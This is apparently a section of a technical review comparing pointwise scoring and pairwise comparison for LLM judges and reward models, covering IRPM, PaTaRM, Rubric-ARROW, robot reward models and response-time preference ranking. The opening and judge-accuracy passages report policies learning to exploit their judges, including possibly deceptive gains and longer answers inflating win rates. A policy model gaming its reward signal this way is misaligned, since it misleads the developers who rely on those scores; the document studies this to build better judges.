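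The policy thus learned to exploit the judge whether the judge scored responses or compared them. The policy trained on comparisons reached 86.2% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, and one trained on scores reached 39.1%, but their judges differed in size (8B and 4B). A higher figure may also just mean more effective deception.

Training with comparisons took about six times as long, so Liu and colleagues ran only one small test. Win rates within a group always average one half, however good the responses become, so they do not show whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked the policy by comparing its responses with fixed answers from GPT-4o.

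### Judge accuracy and training benefit

The same study shows that a judge's benchmark result can be a poor predictor of its value as a reward. For each scoring judge, the table lists its agreement with the gold-standard judge on ordinary responses and what happened in training. An agreement of 100 is perfect, and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Scoring judge | Agreement | Policy's gold-standard score |
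|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned on its own | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold standard almost equally often, but the policies trained with them had opposite outcomes. The judge that agreed most often was among those whose policies collapsed.

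Older results from Lee and colleagues fit this. They trained two reward models for summaries on AI preferences from different prompts. The models predicted human choices 77.9% and 74.2% of the time, but the less accurate one produced the better policy. A reward model trained on human preferences reached 79.3%, but people liked its policy no better than the policy trained with the 74.2% model.

A benchmark measures a judge on responses that already exist, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones and repeats whatever earns the most. Suppose a judge badly overrates one response in 10,000. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples, which would have about a 7% chance of containing such a response. Their longest runs produced over a million responses, so training would come across it more than 100 times even if the policy never changed. If one response in a group of eight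 gets a 9 and the others get a 5, GRPO gives it an advantage of

$$\frac{9 - 5.5}{1.32} = 2.65$$

which is the largest value possible in a group of that size. The policy then produces more responses like it. The calculation works the same way for a response that wrongly wins all its comparisons.

A judge's benchmark accuracy still partly predicts how well the policy trained with it performs, especially between versions of the same judge. When CE-RM-4B averaged four evaluations of each response, its benchmark average rose from 77.4 to 80.2, and with groups of four, its policy's creative-writing score rose from 42.9 to 48.0. The relationship is weaker between different judges. CompassJudger-1 averaged 56.5 on the same benchmarks, about 21 points below CE-RM-4B's 77.4. With groups of four, its policy nearly matched CE-RM-4B's on the original Arena-Hard (75.0 against 75.7) but scored much lower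 in creative writing (27.1 against 42.9).

Training the judge on responses from the policy it will judge can narrow the gap. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) did this with a judge that reasons and then compares several responses at once. As a source of reward, it outperformed gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that was only prompted to judge. It also beat reward models that output a single score, but those models don't reason first, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of comparing from the benefit of reasoning.

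## Training on comparisons, then scoring one item at a time

A judge can learn from comparisons and still score one item at a time when it supplies the reward. The main reason to build one this way is to save compute.

### What a query costs and how much it tells

A comparison without ties carries at most 1 bit of information, and a rating on five levels carries at most $\log_2 5 = 2.3$ bits. Putting eight responses in order takes $\log_2(8!) = 15.3$ bits, so even a judge that never made mistakes would need at least 16 comparisons. Real judges supply less than the maximum. If a judge is right 80% of the time and either response is equally likely to be better, each verdict provides

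$$1 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

The number of queries depends on which pairs the program asks about:

| Method | 8 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response | 8 | 100 |
| Compare each with a fixed reference answer | 8 | 100 |
| Sort by merging, at most | 17 | 573 |
| Compare every pair once | 28 | 4,950 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 56 | 9,900 |

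Comparison queries are also longer, because each one includes two responses. To compare every pair in a group of eight, the judge has to process each response seven times.

Merge sort orders small groups and then combines them, always comparing the best remaining response in one group with the best remaining response in another. It saves queries by assuming that verdicts are transitive. If A beat B and B beat C, it doesn't compare A with C, so it can't detect a cycle, and one wrong verdict can move a response several places. Some pairs also can't be chosen until earlier verdicts are in, which slows down training.

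With a fixed reference, all the queries can run at once. But a win or loss against the reference only splits the group in two, so the policy can't learn which of the winners is best. *IRPM* describes a variant, BRPO, that picks the reference from the group, and notes that the performance loss from this shortcut has not been measured.

### A judge that learns from pairs

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from pairs and scores items one at a time, but it writes no reasoning. A judge that writes a critique first is harder to train this way because its score depends on the critique it happens to write, so the same response might get a 6 on one try and an 8 on the next.

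IRPM, short for Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling, trains such a judge by reinforcement learning. The judge is a Qwen3 model, and the training data are about 21,000 pairs of responses that people had compared. For each pair, training works as follows:

1. The judge reads one response without seeing the other, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10. It does this four times for each response.
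2. The program averages the four scores of each response.
3. An evaluation of the preferred response earns 1 if its score is above the rejected response's average, and −1 otherwise.
4. An evaluation of the rejected response earns 1 if its score is below the preferred response's average, and −1 otherwise.
5. GRPO makes the better-rewarded evaluations of each response more likely.

Suppose the judge scores the preferred response 8, 7, 6 and 4, with an average of 6.25, and the rejected one 7, 5, 5 and 3, with an average of 5. The preferred response's 4 earns −1 because it is below 5, and the rejected response's 7 earns −1 because it is above 6.25. The other six evaluations earn 1. GRPO then gives the 4 an advantage of −1.73 and the other three evaluations of the preferred response 0.58 each. The judge becomes less likely to write critiques like the one that led to the 4, even though nobody has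 specified a correct score.

If people called the preferred response "much better", a score has to clear the other response's average score by more than a point. The score of 6 would then also get −1. Training leaves out pairs in which one response was only slightly better, which raised an 8B judge's accuracy on two benchmarks by 2.2 points. The labels on close pairs were probably noisier.

Comparing each score with an average, rather than with one score from the other side, makes the reward less noisy. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, use a similar reward and derive the size of the effect. If the judge's average scores for the two responses differ by Δ in the right direction, and each score has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, a score falls on the correct side of the other response's average with probability

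$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of scores in the average. With $n = 1$, this is the earlier formula for ranking two items by single scores, including its √2. For a gap as large as the noise, the probability is 76% with one score on the other side and 81% with four. It can't exceed 84%, because the score itself stays noisy. The benefit applies only to training. Once the judge is in use and gives each response one score, the √2 is back.

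The reward in step 3 does not increase as the gap between scores widens. An alternative reward, the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over the other side's scores, always increased with the gap, but training with it collapsed. *IRPM* attributes the collapse to GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards and so keeps reinforcing the most extreme scores even when every score is already on the correct side. Under the simpler reward in step 3, four evaluations that are all on the correct side receive the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the scores stop moving apart.

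### How it compares with judges that see both responses

The most informative test trained four kinds of judge from Qwen3-32B on the same filtered pairs:

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 70.7 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Judge that compares | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

IRPM nearly matches the comparing judge on average, but each does better on one benchmark. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the difference there is about 12 pairs. In another test, which used Qwen3-8B and gave both judges the same number of sampled evaluations in training, the comparing judge was 0.9 to 1.9 points ahead at all three budgets. Learning to score one item at a time therefore seems to make a judge slightly less accurate.

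Part of IRPM's lead over the Bradley-Terry model may come from the written critique. When the 8B version scored responses without writing a critique, its average fell from 74.0 to 71.6. The weak result for regression is not good evidence against training on scores, because the dataset labels pairs rather than single responses.

IRPM still gave the two responses the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs. Averaging eight scores per response cut this to 0.47%. It also raised the 32B judge's average over four benchmarks from 77.2 to 81.4, close to the 81.8 of J1, a strong judge that compares responses. If averaging ranked about 80% of the previously tied pairs correctly, that would account for roughly half of the gain. But scoring each of eight responses eight times takes 64 queries, more than the 56 needed to compare every pair in both orders.

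The post-training experiment used different judges to train Qwen2.5-7B on WebInstruct questions. With IRPM, the policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with definite answers, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than with a Bradley-Terry model or with RRM, a judge that compares responses. IRPM beat RM-R1, another comparing judge, only when it averaged four scores per response, which raised accuracy to 56.6%. *IRPM* reports that single scores needed 8 judgements per prompt, while RRM needed 32. However, RRM compared each response with four sampled rivals, and comparing every pair once would have taken 28 judgements.

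The measured times give a better idea of the savings:

| Judge | Training the judge | Training the policy | Judging time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| RM-R1 | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |

IRPM takes longer to train than RM-R1 but saves 39 hours overall on the first policy. It would save about 61 hours on each further policy trained with the same judge. The plain Bradley-Terry model is the fastest option throughout, so IRPM's extra time is worthwhile only if it produces better rewards.

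### Adding criteria for each request

IRPM judges every response by the same six qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) has the judge add one to three criteria of its own, specific to the request and response. The training reward again depends on whether a score is on the correct side of the other response's average. In PaTaRM, a score on the wrong side earns 0, and the reward for a correct one can grow with the margin. The judge also gets supervised training first.

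Jian and colleagues compared this judge with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small changes in content and avoid being influenced by style.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| Bradley-Terry | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |

The Bradley-Terry model did best on RewardBench, but it scored lower than the untrained model on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, possibly because it had learned to reward the style of the preferred answers. A judge that only ever takes one answer as input can still learn such a preference from its training pairs.

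PaTaRM and the Bradley-Terry model also each chose the best of eight answers to each request. When Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, PaTaRM's choices won 20.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 14.7% for the Bradley-Terry model's choices and 14.2% for random ones. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote them, both models' choices won about 59.9%. IRPM's 8B judge scores within about 1.5 points of PaTaRM's on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, so these benchmarks don't show a clear benefit from the extra criteria.

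In Rubric-ARROW, one model writes a list of criteria from the request alone, and another decides whether a response meets each one. The score is a weighted average of these decisions. Yes-or-no decisions produce many tied scores, so Jiang and colleagues replace each one with the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false". Suppose two responses each meet two of three equally weighted criteria. If the differences are 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2 for one response and 0.9, 0.2 and −0.8 for the other, their scores are 0.5 and 0.1.

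On pairs from InfoBench, this turned 98 of 140 ties into correct choices, compared with 63 for random probabilities. On IFBench, it got 68 of 115 right, compared with 67. The real probabilities thus contained useful information about the tied pairs in InfoBench but almost none about those in IFBench.

Training alternates between the two models. While the criteria stay fixed, the judge learns much as in IRPM. Then the judge stays fixed while the other model writes several lists of criteria for the same request. A list earns a reward if the judge gives the preferred response a higher score than the other when using that list. Long or repetitive lists lose some of that reward.

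Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and several judges. The last column gives the average of the two AlpacaEval figures and four measures of how well the policy follows instructions.

| Judge | AlpacaEval, plain | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 33.5 | 36.2 | 56.1 |
| RM-R1, which compares | 53.2 | 42.7 | 63.2 |
| Rubric-ARROW before reinforcement learning | 51.4 | 44.9 | 63.6 |
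| Rubric-ARROW | 50.9 | 49.3 | 65.4 |

The policy trained with RM-R1 won more often without an adjustment for answer length but did worst of the three trained policies with one, which suggests that longer answers accounted for part of its gain. Most of Rubric-ARROW's improvement came before reinforcement learning on the pairs. In that earlier stage, both models learned from criteria and yes-or-no labels that GPT-5-mini had given to single responses, although the researchers kept only the pairs where those labels agreed with the known preference. Judgements of single responses therefore contributed a good deal to the method's success, as did comparisons.

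### Comparing whole attempts by robots

Comparisons can let researchers train on robot recordings that are hard to score. In an expert's recording, a program can label progress by time alone, so the frame halfway through gets 0.5. That doesn't work for a failed attempt, where the arm may pick up a cup, carry it most of the way and drop it. Someone would have to decide how much progress each frame shows, which is much harder than saying that the expert's attempt was better.

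*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a reward model built from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small VLM, and trained on more than a million recordings. During training, the model receives two videos and an instruction. It estimates progress and success in each frame of one video, then predicts which video better completes the task. The training loss sums the errors on all three outputs. When the model supplies rewards, it receives a single video, and the policy uses the model's progress estimates.

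The program creates the comparisons without a judge. It pairs a successful attempt with a failed one at the same task, or a video that matches the instruction with a video of a different task. It also plays part of an expert's video backwards, so that the arm seems to undo its work, and labels the original as better. These labels contain few of the errors that a VLM would make.

An ablation shows how much the comparisons added. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that the final rewards rank correctly minus the share they rank incorrectly. The attempts came from places absent from the training data.

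| Training | Progress on successful videos (correlation with time) | Order of better and worse attempts (Kendall's τ) | Reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there were no ties, a τ of 0.31 would mean that 66% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.64 would mean 82%. Training on progress alone was enough to follow a successful video but not to recognise a bad attempt. Comparisons helped even before the model had seen any real failures. The last row changes the data as well as the number of comparisons, but without comparisons the model would have had no labels for the failed attempts.

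Liang and colleagues also trained policies on two simulated tasks with smaller versions of these reward models. Over five runs, the policies learned fastest with the version that used both comparisons and failed attempts. On a real robot arm, the full Robometer model raised success on a simple task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward, which learned from ratings. That result is weaker evidence for comparisons, because RoboReward was trained on far less varied data and gives only five levels of score. When both models were trained on RoboReward's data, τ was 0.55 for Robometer and about 0.5 for RoboReward.

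### Keeping the signals separate

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate judges from the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. The first compares the current picture with an earlier one and outputs 1 if the arm is closer to the goal, −1 if it is further away and 0 if there is no valid answer. The second estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and the third determines whether the task is complete. All three learned from the order of frames in recordings, on the assumption that later frames show more progress.

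Each judge then gave rewards to a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The program queried the judge every ten steps and repeated its answer in between. Wu and colleagues report these success rates on simulated tasks:

| Reward | Trained judge | Untrained Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| Completion | 57.0% | 57.6% |
| Comparison with an earlier picture | 56.6% | 53.3% |
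| Sum of all three | 55.3% | Not tested |

The policy started at 55.6%, and training on the simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7%. The progress signal helped most, but its gain over the starting policy is a little under two standard errors. Each figure comes from one training run, so the three signals could rank differently in a repeat.

Comparisons may have done worse because, when repeated over time, they record how often the arm advanced but not how far. Suppose progress goes from 0.2 to 0.3, then to 0.4, and then drops to 0.1. The comparisons give 1, 1 and −1, so the policy earns a total of 1 even though it ends up further from the goal than it started. Most methods in this field avoid the problem by fitting a reward model to the comparisons.

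Adding the three signals did worse than using any of them alone. The comparison signal ranges from −1 to 1, twice the range of the others, so it may have dominated the sum. A comparison also took longer than a progress estimate, 7.1 seconds versus 0.36, because the judge wrote out its reasoning.

Wu and colleagues tested other reward models in the same setting. Robometer reached 57.4% and RoboReward 53.4%, which fits the idea that training on comparisons helps. But their own progress judge reached 58.9% without any comparisons in its training, so they aren't the only way to get a good single score.

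The progress judge also helped select recordings from real robots. After training on recordings that the judge had scored highly, an arm opened a drawer in 37 of 60 attempts, up from 28. When the untrained model selected the recordings instead, the number fell to 11.

### Recording the strength of a preference

An ordinary preference label doesn't show how strongly someone preferred the winner. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds information about strength without asking people for a number. People tend to choose faster when they have a clear preference, so it ranks comparisons by response time, separately for each person because some people are slower than others.

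The reward model then learns to reproduce this ranking. Take two comparisons by the same person, where $s_1$ is the difference in reward between winner and loser in the faster one and $s_2$ is the difference in the slower one. The probability of the observed ranking is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for a difference of zero, which should rank below both comparisons. If $s_1$ is 1.7 and $s_2$ is 0.5, the probability is 0.42. Swapping the two values lowers it to 0.17, so training favours the larger difference for the faster choice. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same probability, 0.53, in both cases. With only one comparison in the ranking, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

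On artificial data with simulated response times, Kaufmann and colleagues matched the Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. A foundation model's response time probably depends more on output length than on confidence. The share of repeated comparisons that an item wins might be a better signal of confidence, though it requires extra queries.

### Sending doubtful pairs to a better judge

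A designer can also save queries by starting with a judge that takes little compute and using a better one only when the first is uncertain. ROVED applies this idea to robot training.

How many queries this saves depends on how often the first judge is uncertain. Suppose a program uses separate scores when they differ and asks for a comparison when they tie. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5's scores tied about 60% of the time. By rough arithmetic, the program would choose correctly about 77% of the time with those scores, a few percentage points less than with comparisons alone. For a group of eight, however, the same tie rate would mean 8 scores and about 17 comparisons, a total of about 25 queries, which is hardly fewer than the 28 needed to compare every pair.

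With IRPM's tie rate of 8.2%, the same group would need only about two comparisons on top of the 8 scores, so a better scorer means far fewer comparisons. But the combination can't catch the scorer's confident mistakes. If the scorer always adds a point for an assertive tone, the scores differ, and the program never sends the pair to the better judge.

### The question in training and the answer in use

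The choice between scoring and comparing arises twice, when collecting labels and when setting the reward, and experiments often test only one of these choices. Wang and colleagues' drawer experiment tested the choice for labels, while Elo-Evolve mainly tested the choice for the reward.

The results here favour using single scores as the reward when the number of queries must be limited. IRPM is one or two points less accurate than a comparing judge trained with the same budget, but it needs far fewer queries for each group. In the robot experiment, using comparisons directly as the reward also did worse than using progress estimates, though only by about two points.

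The case for comparisons as training labels is less settled. In Robometer, comparisons made failed attempts usable, which is a benefit even if a judge could score those attempts accurately at greater expense. None of these experiments had one foundation model both score and compare the same items, trained the same kind of single-item judge on each set of labels, and then used the two judges to train policies. The comparisons also came from people, known outcomes or the order of frames, and a VLM's comparisons would contain more errors.

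When a judge trained on comparisons scores one response at a time, it avoids cyclic preferences and any new position bias. It would still keep any learned preference for confident or polished answers, because it can recognise those features in a single response.
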